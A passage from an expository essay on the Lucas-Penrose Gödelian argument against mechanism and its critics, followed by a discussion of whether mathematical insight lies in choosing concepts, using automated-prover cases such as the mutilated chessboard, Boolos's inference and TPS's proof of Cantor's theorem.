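2. F cannot prove G(F), so F would not capture everything they can establish after all.
3. So mathematicians are not "using a knowably sound algorithm in order to ascertain mathematical truth".
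4. If they could know F at all, they could inspect its axioms and rules. They would not rely on rules they found dubious, so they would see that F was sound.
5. An F that they could never know is too implausible to take seriously.
6. So there is no such F.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this as far as step 3. He found the book's other argument much more interesting, and complained that Penrose had buried it so deeply that most commentators missed it. Penrose (1996), replying to his critics, restated it as the reasoning of an imagined mathematician:

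1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F contains every method of mathematical proof that people can in principle reach.
2. Then F must be sound. So must F′, which is F together with the statement "I am F".
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that if I am F, this sentence is true. F′ is supposed to contain all reasoning of that kind.
5. So I can establish something that F′ cannot, which contradicts the supposition. I am not F, whichever system F is.

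This version does not require anyone to inspect F. The soundness of F follows from the supposition and the mathematician's confidence in mathematical proof, so the appeal to what we can see now occurs in step 2.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published the standard objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Gödel's proof establishes only Con(F) → G, which F can also prove. Lucas's step 4 also requires people to know that F is consistent, which the proof does not establish.

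Standing outside the system doesn't give it to them either. Krajewski mentions New Foundations, a set theory that Quine proposed in 1937. For over eighty years any logician could have described its Gödel sentence, but nobody knew whether the theory was consistent, so nobody could see whether the sentence was true. (Randall Holmes's consistency proof, which Sky Wilshaw checked in Lean, settled the matter in 2024.)

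Lucas recognized the difficulty, admitting in the 1961 paper that "there is no absolute proof" of a machine's consistency. He later answered that anyone who seriously proposes a machine as a model of the mind has to vouch for its consistency, so he can take the mechanist's word for it. Krajewski replies that a mechanist who could reliably tell consistent machines from inconsistent ones would be doing something no program can do. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2020) traces the mistake to a misreading of Gödel. A mechanical rule assigns every machine a sentence that is true but that the machine cannot prove, provided the machine is consistent, but no such rule determines which machines are consistent.

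Krajewski then applies the diagonal argument to Lucas himself. Suppose Lucas has a mechanical rule that gives, for every consistent machine, a sentence the machine does not produce.

1. Let A be the set of all the answers the rule gives, and suppose that A is consistent.
2. Since the rule is mechanical, some machine M produces exactly the sentences in A.
3. M is consistent, so the rule answers it with a sentence that M does not produce.
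4. But that sentence is one of the rule's answers. It belongs to A, so M does produce it.

This is a contradiction, so A is inconsistent. Anyone who accepts all the answers therefore accepts inconsistent claims. Lucas could say that he follows no mechanical rule, and he describes his method as "a certain style of arguing" that nobody can fully specify. But if he means that no machine could follow this method, he is assuming what he set out to prove.

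### Not knowing one's own program

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty, that each of us may be a machine but unable to find out which one. In that case Lucas could not construct his own Gödel sentence, because the construction starts from a description of the system.

Penrose answers that we could recognize the axioms and rules we reason by. Chalmers thinks this underestimates how complex a computational model of a mathematician might be. The model could simulate an entire brain, taking in a statement and eventually outputting "yes" or "no". A theorem of the logician William Craig guarantees that some set of axioms has the same consequences as the simulation. But the rules of the resulting system may be about as complex as the brain, so nobody could be expected to inspect them and see that they are valid. Putnam similarly pointed out that someone can have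 the complete text of an ordinary program and still be unable to tell what it will do.

Neuroscientists might discover the program by studying brains. Chalmers replies that they would be using observations, which are not part of F, and that using outside evidence to conclude that F is consistent involves no contradiction. Gödel's theorem rules out only F proving its own consistency.

Penrose grants that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible. He finds it far-fetched, because it would have to correctly answer questions that even the standard axioms of set theory leave open. Such questions played no part in our remote ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection is more likely to have favored a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. This is a reasonable worry, but it is an argument from plausibility, and Gödel's theorem was supposed to provide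 a proof.

### Fallible mathematicians

In 1950 Turing also pointed out that people often give wrong answers themselves. Putnam suggested to Lucas that humans might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them.

Lucas answers that human contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions. An inconsistent system can prove any statement, but people who notice that they have contradicted themselves retract something. Penrose similarly holds that mathematicians' errors are correctable, and that his argument concerns what people can perceive in principle. He warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse too.

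Both replies make it believable, but not certain, that our methods are consistent. Frege tried to be consistent too, and his system turned out to be inconsistent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2018), in *Incompleteness ex machina*, considers it the key point that mathematicians are not absolutely certain their systems are consistent, and machines wouldn't be either. A program could come to trust PA for the reasons people do, such as Gentzen's proof and a long history of use without a contradiction. It would sometimes be wrong, but Aaronson notes that an AI "wouldn't need to be infallible to change the world beyond recognition".

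Lucas had considered a program of roughly this kind, an idea he credits to the philosopher Carl Hempel and the logician Hartley Rogers. The program provisionally adds unproved statements to its axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas pointed out that it might add ¬G instead of G. If the original system is consistent, adding ¬G never leads to a contradiction, so trial and error would never reveal the mistake. The program therefore needs some reason to choose G, but it can use the same reason people do, which is that they think the system is consistent.

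Lucas also argues that the enlarged program still follows definite rules, so it has a Gödel sentence of its own. Putnam denied that Gödel's theorem applies to programs that can retract results they have already proved. Even if Lucas is right, the original question remains: could people know that the enlarged program is consistent?

### The paradox in trusting oneself

Penrose's "I am F" argument avoids most of these objections because it doesn't require anyone to examine F. Chalmers found no obvious flaw in it at first. He eventually decided, largely through discussions with Daryl McCullough, that the problem is the seemingly harmless assumption that we know we are sound.

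To see why, read □A as "the reasoner believes A" instead of "F proves A". The derivability conditions D1 to D3 then become modest assumptions about a careful reasoner. If she can assert A, she can assert that she believes A. She knows that she draws simple inferences, and she knows that she is aware of her beliefs. Now add that she asserts her own consistency, ¬□⊥. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G equivalent to ¬□G, and the steps that led to the second incompleteness theorem lead to trouble:

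1. From D1, D2 and D3 she can derive ¬□⊥ → G.
2. She asserts ¬□⊥, so she can assert G.
3. By D1 she can then assert □G.
4. But G is equivalent to ¬□G, so she can assert that too, and she has contradicted herself.

None of these steps assumes that the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption for his contradiction, because a reasoner who trusts its own soundness reaches a contradiction with or without supposing "I am F".

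Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if the reasoner may assert only statements that a particular computation never halts, a class that includes Gödel sentences. He imagines a reasoner that asserts all the true statements of this kind and nothing else. It can privately trust itself without contradiction, because the diagonal sentence that causes the paradox is not of this kind.

Krajewski thinks that even this restricted version fails. A contradiction follows if the mind is equivalent to F and we know that F is sound. But knowing that *we* are sound lets us conclude that F is sound only if we also know that we are F. He adds that the philosopher Peter Koellner has studied the argument in a formal arithmetic with a predicate for knowledge, and that the argument's strict counterpart fails in that system.

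The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, derives a paradox from even fewer assumptions. Let K(⌜A⌝) mean "I know A", and assume only that whatever I know is true. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to ¬K(⌜G⌝). If I know G, then G is true, so I don't know it. Therefore I don't know G. Since this conclusion is equivalent to G, I have proved G from premises I know, and ought to know it. This is a form of the Knower paradox. The easiest way out is to deny that going through a proof from known premises always yields knowledge, which is uncomfortable for Lucas because his step 4 assumes that it does.

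One commenter on Schwarz's post replied in 2026 that this looks very like the liar paradox, since knowing something implies that it is true. The same problem arises with "true, and the sky is blue". Schwarz largely agreed, and also conceded a gap in his second argument, which uses belief instead of knowledge. The resemblance hardly helps Lucas, though, because anyone who uses the notion of "seeing to be true" to prove that minds surpass machines first has to explain how that notion avoids the paradoxes.

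### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel was convinced that the mind is not a machine, but he did not think his theorem proved it. In a 1951 lecture, which Krajewski quotes, he concluded only that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems". A diophantine problem asks whether an equation such as x² + y² = z² has solutions in whole numbers, and "absolutely unsolvable" means unsolvable by any proof the human mind can conceive.

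Suppose that some machine produces exactly the arithmetical statements people can prove, and that these are all true. The machine is then consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true and the machine does not produce it. People therefore cannot prove the sentence, and they cannot refute it either, because it is true. By a later theorem, the sentence is equivalent to the statement that a particular diophantine equation has no solution, so people could never determine whether that equation has one.

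Both halves of the disjunction may be true. Gödel believed the first half and rejected the second, because he was confident that people can in principle answer every mathematical question they can pose. But he told the logician Hao Wang that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and might even be discovered empirically, though people could never prove that it was equivalent or that all its theorems were correct.

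Koellner has proved a precise version of the disjunction, but he doubts that either half can be settled. He thinks either the idea of everything an idealized mind could prove is too vague for the halves to have a definite truth value, or the halves are good candidates for absolutely undecidable statements.

### A Gödel sentence for humanity

It helps to imagine that Gödel's machine has turned up. Suppose that idealized mathematicians, who never die or run out of paper, write every arithmetical sentence they come to accept on a list. A program P prints the same list. Given the code of P, there is an arithmetical formula List(x) which means that the sentence with code x eventually appears. The diagonal lemma then yields a sentence H such that

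PA ⊢ H ↔ ¬List(⌜H⌝).

If the mathematicians ever write down H, it is on the list and therefore false. A calculation in PA confirms that H is on the list, which proves ¬H, so if they accept PA and its consequences, they have also contradicted themselves. If they never write down H, it is true but missing from their list.

If they now read P, they can construct H and follow all of this reasoning, but they can't add H to the list without making a mistake. They are like someone who has to reply "yes" or "no" to the question "Will you reply 'no'?" Either reply is wrong. A bystander can give the right answer, but this doesn't mean that the bystander understands the question better.

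One might object that the list should include whatever the mathematicians accept in private, written down or not. Then they cannot accept H even privately without error, though they can accept that *if* the list is sound, H is true. So if P describes them correctly and they make no mistakes, they will never become convinced that the list is sound. If someone gave them P with good evidence that it is reliable, they might then accept H, but P would have to take their receiving that evidence into account. Otherwise P describes mathematicians who never received it, and H is no longer a Gödel sentence for the ones who did.

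Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a theorem about AI systems along these lines. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may abstain. People trust it if they assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. No system can have all three properties. In the simplest case, a system A judges whether programs always halt, and someone writes a program that does the following:

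1. It asks A whether this very program always halts.
2. If A answers "yes", it loops forever.
3. Otherwise it stops.

If A is accurate, it cannot answer "yes", so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, yet A can never give the correct answer. The theorem is rigorous, but people have this advantage only because they assume that A is accurate, and they can be no surer that the program stops than they are of that assumption. The same trick would work on a human expert if the program used her answer in place of A's.

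### A blocked chess position

In 2017 Penrose and his colleagues at the newly founded Penrose Institute offered more practical evidence, publishing a chess position to show that chess engines lack understanding. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Black leads 33 points to 4 by Shannon's piece values, and engines evaluated the position as winning for Black.

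A person can see that White is safe. All of Black's pieces except the bishops are stuck behind blocked pawns. The bishops all stand on dark squares, so they can never attack a light one. White's pawns are on light squares, and White can move the king between e2 and f1, which are also light, until the fifty-move rule ends the game in a draw.

This is an embarrassing failure of scoring, since most of Black's 33 points belong to pieces that cannot move, but it is not evidence of something that no computation could find. The bishops can occupy the 26 dark squares available to them in 2,600 ways. With the king on either of its two squares, that makes 5,200 positions, and a program could verify that Black has no capture or check in any of them. That is a tiny fraction of the number of positions Deep Blue examined every second. Panigrahy and Sharan note that many advanced engines still misjudge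 certain positions that human experts find relatively easy, and think the engines' narrow approach is the likely cause.

### What survives

Most logicians reject Lucas's and Penrose's conclusions, but for different reasons. Some reply that we may be consistent machines without knowing it, others that we may be inconsistent machines. Krajewski admits that the critics seem to disagree, but their replies cover both possibilities, so the argument fails to show that we are not machines, whether or not we are consistent.

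A limit on self-knowledge remains. Nobody can prove, of any single program, both that it matches everything people can prove and that it is sound. The same limit would apply to a machine reasoning about its own program, so it gives people no advantage.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply to only one of the four achievements for which people credit Gödel with insight, namely accepting the unprovable sentence as true. Lucas himself calls the construction of the sentence "a standard procedure" that a machine could carry out. A search can in principle reach the proofs of the incompleteness theorems. Lucas observes that people respond to contradictions by rejecting the faulty axioms and trying to formulate better ones, but he gives no argument that a machine couldn't do the same. A search program could therefore discover the diagonal argument even if Lucas were right about minds.

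Penrose's wider position doesn't rest on Gödel alone. In a conversation recorded in 2024 and released in November 2026 in FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he explains why he believes that consciousness goes beyond computable physics and how the collapse of the quantum wave function may be involved. But his case against an unknowable algorithm has weakened. He doubted that either natural selection or deliberate AI construction could produce the required mathematical ability from rules nobody could survey. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Nobody can read through a large trained model and certify its rules as sound. The proof therefore shows that a program can do very advanced mathematics without resting on rules that people recognize as valid, though it doesn't show that human minds work this way.

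The Princeton mathematician Peter Sarnak responded to that proof in Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026). He calls the hypothesis verified but not yet proven, because for him having a theorem means we can "understand it and explain it and put it in a lecture". This requirement concerns the purpose of mathematics, and it would make sense even if every human thought were a computation. Sarnak also said that the machines had used tools that people developed, and could go further than us because they build on our work.

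## The view that the insight lies in choosing the right concepts

Sarnak's point about borrowed tools leads to a third position. Its supporters accept that thinking is a kind of computation, so they don't object in principle to a machine that proves Gödel's theorems. But they doubt that searching is the hard part. A short search can succeed only after somebody has found the representation, definition or lemma that makes it short, and they think insight consists mainly of finding it.

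Turing's 1948 report contains an early version of the idea. A machine that carries out any program exactly as written has perfect discipline, but Turing thought intelligence takes more than that. He called the rest "initiative" and proposed to find out what it is in people and then copy it in machines. He suggested that initiative is largely search. Supporters of the third position also ask what initiative is, but they don't accept that it is largely search, because a search needs a language to search in.

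In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter illustrates the difference with a puzzle in which the player tries to turn the string MI into MU. The player may add U to a string that ends in I, double everything after the M, replace III with U, or delete UU. A program that only applies these rules will print MII, MIU, MIIII and so on forever, without reaching MU or establishing that it can't. The proof that it can't comes from counting the I's. MI has one I, and the rules can change that count only by doubling it or subtracting three. Neither operation produces a multiple of three unless the count was already a multiple of three. MU has zero I's, and zero is a multiple of three, so the player can never reach it.

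Hofstadter calls this jumping out of the system. He thinks people do it far more readily than programs, but unlike Lucas he does not conclude that it goes beyond computation. The brain of someone who jumps out of the MU rules still follows its own rules. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg, who wrote *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, emphasizes the leading ideas of proofs. For the incompleteness theorems, these include the diagonal lemma and moving between object theory and metatheory. Sieg and Clinton Field built such ideas into their search program AProS.

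*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2025) gives the most explicit recent statement of this view. It defines a concept as anything that reshapes a search. An implicit concept changes which moves a searcher tries first, like a chess player's sense that a position looks dangerous. An explicit concept adds moves that did not exist before. For example, multiplying XLVII by MCXII is hard in Roman numerals, but a child who has learned decimal notation can multiply 47 by 1,112. Asvin G. thinks implicit concepts are enough for chess, but that a single mathematical problem can require a new explicit one, because "no amount of better pruning will find" a necessary computation that does not exist in the solver's language.

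That is a direct challenge to the analogy with chess, and there are problems on which one can test it.

### A chessboard without two corners

Thirty-two dominoes can cover a chessboard if each covers two neighboring squares. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares?

Trying placements is discouraging because each failure rules out only one arrangement and perhaps a few like it. Considering the colors of the squares gives the answer at once. Every domino covers one black and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one color and 32 of the other, which the dominoes cannot cover.

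In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed this "mutilated chessboard" as a hard problem for automated reasoning. The usual translation into logic doesn't mention colors. It has a yes-or-no variable for each of the 108 possible domino positions. For each square, it states that exactly one of the dominoes that could cover that square is present. Because the number of placements is finite, a program can derive a contradiction from these statements by resolution.

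Each statement in a resolution proof does little more than rule out one partial placement of dominoes. Resolution can express "the dominoes so far cover as many black squares as white ones" only by spelling out combinations of individual positions, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the board. In *Mutilated chessboard problem is exponentially hard for resolution* (2004), Misha Alekhnovich proved that even the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the size of the board.

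Adding the colors does not help by itself. Heule, Kiesl and Biere, in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, point out that the colors can be built into the formula by dropping some of its statements. The smaller formula keeps "at least one domino" for squares of the more common color and "at most one domino" for the others. Any resolution proof from the smaller formula is also a proof from the full one, so it can't be shorter than the shortest proof from the full formula. But the problem becomes easy with a rule for adding inequalities, because the 32 squares of the more common color require at least 32 dominoes and the other 30 allow at most 30. A good representation therefore needs both the new concept and rules that can use it.

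Paulson's *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board* gives a concise proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. The proof is concise because he expressed the problem through inductive definitions, and he calls the exercise "an object lesson in choosing a good formalization".

### A short proof without colors

*Encoding Redundancy for Satisfaction-Driven Clause Learning* (Heule and colleagues, 2019) presents SaDiCaL, a solver that does well on large boards even though it only places dominoes. This suggests that better pruning can help, because otherwise no such program should do well.

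An ordinary solver guesses values for variables until it runs into a contradiction, then records a statement that excludes the combination responsible. SaDiCaL can also discard a placement that has not led to any contradiction:

1. Take the dominoes placed so far.
2. Build a small auxiliary formula. Any solution to it describes a different placement that leaves the rest of the problem at least as solvable.
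3. If the auxiliary formula has a solution, exclude the current placement and go on.

Suppose two horizontal dominoes lie one directly below the other. Two vertical dominoes side by side would cover the same four squares, so replacing the first pair with the second in any complete covering gives another complete covering. A proof can therefore exclude the first pair. Mathematicians do the same when they argue "without loss of generality", and alpha-beta pruning uses a similar idea.

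The solver that won the main international competition in 2018 did much worse on these boards:

| Board | 2018 competition winner | SaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 52 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 16 × 16 | 380 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 17 × 17 | 2,418 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 18 × 18 | over an hour | 44 seconds |

Each extra row and column multiplied the winning solver's time by six or seven. The odd boards have a still simpler solution, because removing two squares from a 15 × 15 board leaves an odd number of squares and dominoes cover an even number. Resolution cannot make use of this argument either. When Heule and colleagues ran SaDiCaL with an older, weaker test for which placements to discard, it solved none of the four boards within an hour. The improvement came from better pruning, without new variables or colors.

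So Asvin G.'s claim is too strong, at least for this problem. But people arguably supplied the decisive concept when they designed a proof system that permits "without loss of generality" arguments. SaDiCaL also proves the result for one board at a time, while the coloring argument covers boards of every size with any two squares of the same color missing.

The machine's proofs led people to a new kind of general argument. While examining proofs from a related solver, Heule and colleagues noticed some unusually short statements that excluded two patterns: a pair of stacked horizontal dominoes, and a horizontal domino on top of two vertical ones. Excluding both patterns everywhere on an n × n board takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n³ and leaves a formula that an ordinary solver can handle easily. They wrote a tool to list those steps, and the proof for a 50 × 50 board then took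 a second to produce. That proof has 91,665 steps, or 18,845,988 when translated into an older format that a verified checker could read.

A program can also get around the exponential barrier by introducing abbreviations. Extended resolution adds one rule to resolution that lets a proof define a new variable in terms of existing ones. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) uses this rule to handle the mutilated board column by column. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) uses new variables to do arithmetic with remainders after division by three. As in Hofstadter's puzzle, remainders are enough, because the numbers of black and white squares differ by one or two, which is not a multiple of three. This approach works for boards larger than 1000 × 1000. In one version, the proof is smaller than the formula it refutes for boards of 380 × 380 and up.

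Programs can recover the checkerboard pattern from the uncolored formula. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes an automated process that adapts solvers to particular families of problems. On the mutilated chessboard, the baseline solver solved two of five test cases. An adapted solver whose proofs could use counting solved all five and was about 356,000 times faster, or 13,300 times including the time to verify the proofs. Another adapted solver, which had to write its proofs in a more basic format, solved three and was only about 1.5 times faster. Because the coloring argument has been in print for decades, these results are stronger evidence that a program could use the argument than that it could invent it. But comparing the two adapted solvers does measure how much difference the proof language makes.

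### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the American philosopher George Boolos published an example in which the cost of a poor representation is beyond astronomical. It has five axioms:

1. f(n, e) = s(e)
2. f(e, s(y)) = s(s(f(e, y)))
3. f(s(x), s(y)) = f(x, f(s(x), y))
4. D(e)
5. If D(x), then D(s(x))

Read e as the number 1 and s as "add one". The conclusion to prove is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 is short for s(s(s(s(e)))).

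The first three axioms define a function that grows extremely fast. They imply that f(1, n) is 2n, f(2, n) is 2ⁿ, and f(3, n) is a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one before. The value of f(3, 5) is already 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

The conclusion obviously follows. 1 has the property D, so 2 has it, so 3 has it, and so on up to f(5, 5). But that proof is too long for anyone to write down. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Boolos that every derivation in a cut-free first-order system needs a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5). A cut-free system doesn't use lemmas, and first-order logic can make general statements about things but not about sets or properties of things. The restriction to cut-free systems matters in practice because the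 standard automated provers use them.

Second-order logic also allows general statements about sets, and there Boolos found a proof that takes about a page. In outline:

1. Call a set inductive if it contains e and, whenever it contains x, also contains s(x). Call something a number if every inductive set contains it.
2. Call x good if f(x, y) is a number for every number y.
3. e is good, because f(e, e) is s(e), which is a number, and going from y to s(y) only applies s twice more.
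4. If x is good, so is s(x). To see this, note first that f(s(x), e) is again s(e). Next, suppose that f(s(x), y) is a number. Since x is good, f(x, f(s(x), y)) is a number too, and by axiom 3 this is f(s(x), s(y)).
5. Applying step 4 four times shows that 5 is good. 5 is also a number, so f(5, 5) is a number.
6. By axioms 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set. That set contains every number, including f(5, 5).

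The axioms and the conclusion are entirely first-order. Only the route between them uses sets.

Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a higher-order system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function of their length. In a related example, we can use the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "S has no proof in PA with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If S had such a short proof, PA could also prove that the proof exists, which would refute S and make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, S is true. PA can also prove S by checking every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, but its shortest proof of S has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Adding Con(PA) as an axiom turns the reasoning in this paragraph into a proof of ordinary length. An ideal search in PA would eventually reach S, so the advantage of insight from outside PA is that it makes the proof short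 enough to find.

### What the provers needed

Higher-order provers can express Boolos's short proof, but none of the current ones solved the problem unaided when Benzmüller and colleagues tested them. The researchers then supplied two definitions. The first defines an inductive set, and the second defines a relation p that holds between x and y if f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set, that is, if f(x, y) is a number.

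With these definitions, three programs found a proof within the 300-second limit. E took 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition 85.7 and Leo-III 231.0. E's proof has only 45 inferences. When the researchers merged the two definitions into one, E took 0.3 seconds.

This surprised them, because they had expected to have to supply the lemmas as well. The programs found those themselves, including the equivalent of step 4 above, the central step of the argument. They also came close to the notion of a good x, by picking out the x for which the values of y that satisfy p form an inductive set. People contributed only the definition of an inductive set and the idea of applying it to the values of f.

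The programs did not find the definitions because designers have built provers to search without lemmas, so they cannot reach the short proof. Higher-order provers have some ability to guess new expressions, but *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes this ability as "far too weak" in general.

Benzmüller and colleagues think the definitions are less mysterious than they look. When a problem defines a function step by step, as axioms 1 to 3 do, a program could routinely introduce the corresponding notion of an inductive set, and then a relation that holds when the function's values stay inside every such set. That would probably be enough for Boolos's problem and others like it. But people extracted this recipe after seeing the solution, much as the diagonal lemma became a recipe after Gödel.

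### Concepts as points in a larger space

A defender of search can accept everything so far and answer that a program can search through definitions as well as lemmas. Extended resolution already allows proof steps that define new variables. On this account, the coloring, the inductive sets and the provability predicate all belong to a larger search space, and the people who found them were searching it.

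This is true in principle, but it leaves the practical problem unsolved. Written in symbols, the merged definition that E needed is about 25 characters long and uses 13 different characters. Those characters can form about 7 × 10²⁷ strings of that length. If a program gave E 0.3 seconds to try each one, the search would take billions of times the age of the universe. A grammar would eliminate most of the strings as meaningless, and simple rules would remove many duplicates, but the program would still need a way to identify the promising definitions among the rest.

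Chess programs can score positions by counting pieces, but a definition has no such obvious score. It doesn't make anything new provable, since one could replace the defined term with its definition in any proof that uses it. It can only shorten a later proof, which the program does not have yet. Near misses may also be hard to recognize. For example, the definition of an inductive set without the clause about s is almost right but would be useless for Boolos's problem.

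One way to score a candidate definition could be to add it, run a prover briefly, and see whether the prover succeeds. This works well when the right definition makes the problem easy, as with E, but it gives no guidance when every candidate fails. Another way is to reward definitions that shorten proofs already in a library. Asvin G. proposes a similar method called automated refactoring, in which a program looks for a structure that recurs in many proofs and names it. Normal subgroups in algebra were probably defined this way, because mathematicians kept needing the same assumption. He also suggests extracting concepts that trained models have learned implicitly, or designing new systems of axioms and judging them by the mathematics they make possible.

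His essay is already out of date in one respect. He says that AI systems cannot yet prove deep theorems, and imagines a 10,000-page Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that contains no reusable ideas. An actual Lean proof appeared on 20 November 2026. According to Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it is about 17 million lines long. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, complain that such proofs give people no understanding, but the proof could still contain new concepts, since a useful lemma or definition may be there without anyone having picked it out. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked an earlier AI proof, of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

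Shortening proofs is only part of a concept's value. Asvin G. argues that the best concepts also raise questions that nobody could have asked before. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler showed that no walk crosses each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, by counting how many bridges meet at each piece of land. His argument led to the notion of a graph, a set of points joined by lines, which later became useful in topology and in ranking web pages. A program that scored the notion by how much it shortened existing proofs would have missed most of this value. Gödel would also have learned very little from scoring his provability predicate this way in 1930, when there were hardly any proofs for it to shorten.

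## Did programs find the diagonal argument, or were they given it?

Since the 1980s, several programs have proved Gödel's theorems and Cantor's. Their designers usually recorded what the program started with, what it still had to find and how long it took. The starting point matters most, because a program given the diagonal lemma as an axiom has much less to do than Gödel did in 1930, when he had few earlier proofs to learn from.

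### Cantor's theorem in 32 seconds

In the clearest success, which is also one of the oldest, the prover TPS proved Cantor's theorem that a set has more subsets than members. Andrews, Miller and colleagues printed the output of the run in *Automating Higher-Order Logic* (1984).

TPS works in Alonzo Church's type theory, a higher-order logic. A set in this logic is a function that returns "true" for its members and "false" for everything else, so S(x) means that x is in S. The notation λw. A(w) means the function that turns w into A(w). If A(w) is a condition on w, this function is the set of things that meet the condition, and no added axiom is needed for the set to exist. The types make S(S) ungrammatical, so Russell's paradox doesn't arise.

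In this language, Cantor's theorem is

¬∃G ∀F ∃j (G(j) = F).

Here j is an individual, F is a set of individuals, and G is a function that assigns a set to each individual. The theorem means that no such function reaches every set. Neither the statement nor the rules of the logic contain anything about diagonals. The run went as follows:

1. Suppose that some G does reach every set. Then for every F there is an individual j with G(j) = F. Since j depends on F, call it J(F).
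2. Replace "=" with its definition. In this logic, G(J(F)) = F means that every property of G(J(F)) is also a property of F. So for every set F and every property Q, either G(J(F)) lacks Q or F has Q.
3. Look for a choice of F and Q that makes this statement contradictory. There is none, so make a second copy of the statement, with its own F and Q, and look for choices that make the two copies contradict each other.
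4. Work out which parts of the copies have to clash. After 9.8 seconds TPS had a suitable pattern, in which one copy becomes "φ or φ" and the other becomes "not φ or not φ".
5. Find sets and properties that produce this pattern. An algorithm by the computer scientist Gérard Huet had done so after 25.4 seconds.

TPS found Cantor's diagonal set, λw. ¬G(w)(w), which contains every w that is not a member of G(w). It then wrote out a proof in ordinary logical steps and finished after 31.8 seconds.

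Huet's algorithm performs higher-order unification, which works like the matching in the barber example except that the unknown can also be a function or a set. To see how that leads to the diagonal, write j for J(F) and let Q be the property of containing j. Since G(j) = F, j is in F exactly when it is in G(j). A contradiction therefore requires a set F for which the opposite holds:

F(j) = ¬G(j)(j).

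Solving this for F means deciding which occurrences of j on the right to replace with the variable w. There are four possibilities:

| Candidate for F | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| λw. ¬G(j)(j) | everything or nothing, depending on whether j is in G(j) |
| λw. ¬G(w)(j) | every w whose set does not contain j |
| λw. ¬G(j)(w) | every w that is not in j's set |
| λw. ¬G(w)(w) | every w that is not in its own set |

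All four candidates give the right-hand side of the equation when applied to j. But j is short for J(F), so the first three define F in terms of itself, and expanding them would never end. Only the fourth, Cantor's diagonal set, is defined without j, so a routine check for circular solutions selects it.

In the actual run, TPS had to find the set and the properties together. The unification algorithm can run forever on a bad pattern, so TPS alternated between working on the patterns it had and generating new ones. Andrews and colleagues also instructed TPS to argue by contradiction, to make the output easier to follow. They write that it would have found a proof without this instruction.

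The choice of language helped much more. In first-order set theory, variables don't range over conditions, so a program has to choose the condition that defines the diagonal set from an infinite supply, and ordinary unification can't do this. The encyclopedia article *Cantor's theorem* describes the proof as rather difficult for an automated prover, mainly because of the diagonal set. In higher-order logic, the proof has become routine. In *Cantor's Theorem*, a short file for the proof assistant Isabelle, Makarius proves the theorem with a one-word command and remarks that such automated proofs are shorter but don't show why or how the argument works.

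In this case, the search did find the diagonal. It used general tools that Church and Huet did not design around Cantor's theorem, and nothing in those tools indicates that w should appear twice. Someone who thinks insight lies in the choice of concepts could still say that Church and Huet did for Cantor's theorem what the definition of an inductive set did for Boolos's inference, though their tools are more general than that definition.

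### Self-application from two combinators

The diagonal lemma gives something that Cantor's theorem does not, namely a sentence D that is equivalent to A(⌜D⌝) for any chosen formula A(x). Combinatory logic, a minimal language in which expressions act on one another, has a close counterpart. Its basic expressions, called combinators, each come with a rewriting rule. Two of them are

Bxyz = x(yz) and Wxy = xyy,

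where xyz is short for (xy)z. A fixed-point combinator is an expression Θ such that Θx = x(Θx) for every x. It provides, for any x, something that x leaves unchanged.

In the late 1980s Larry Wos and William McCune, the author of EQP, used automated provers at Argonne National Laboratory to look for fixed-point combinators made only from a few given ones. Their "kernel method" divides the job in two. It first looks for an expression K such that K = xK, and then for a combinator that turns any x into the corresponding K. With B and W, one can take A = W(B(Bx)):

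1. AA = W(B(Bx))A = B(Bx)AA = Bx(AA).
2. So AAA = Bx(AA)A = x(AAA).

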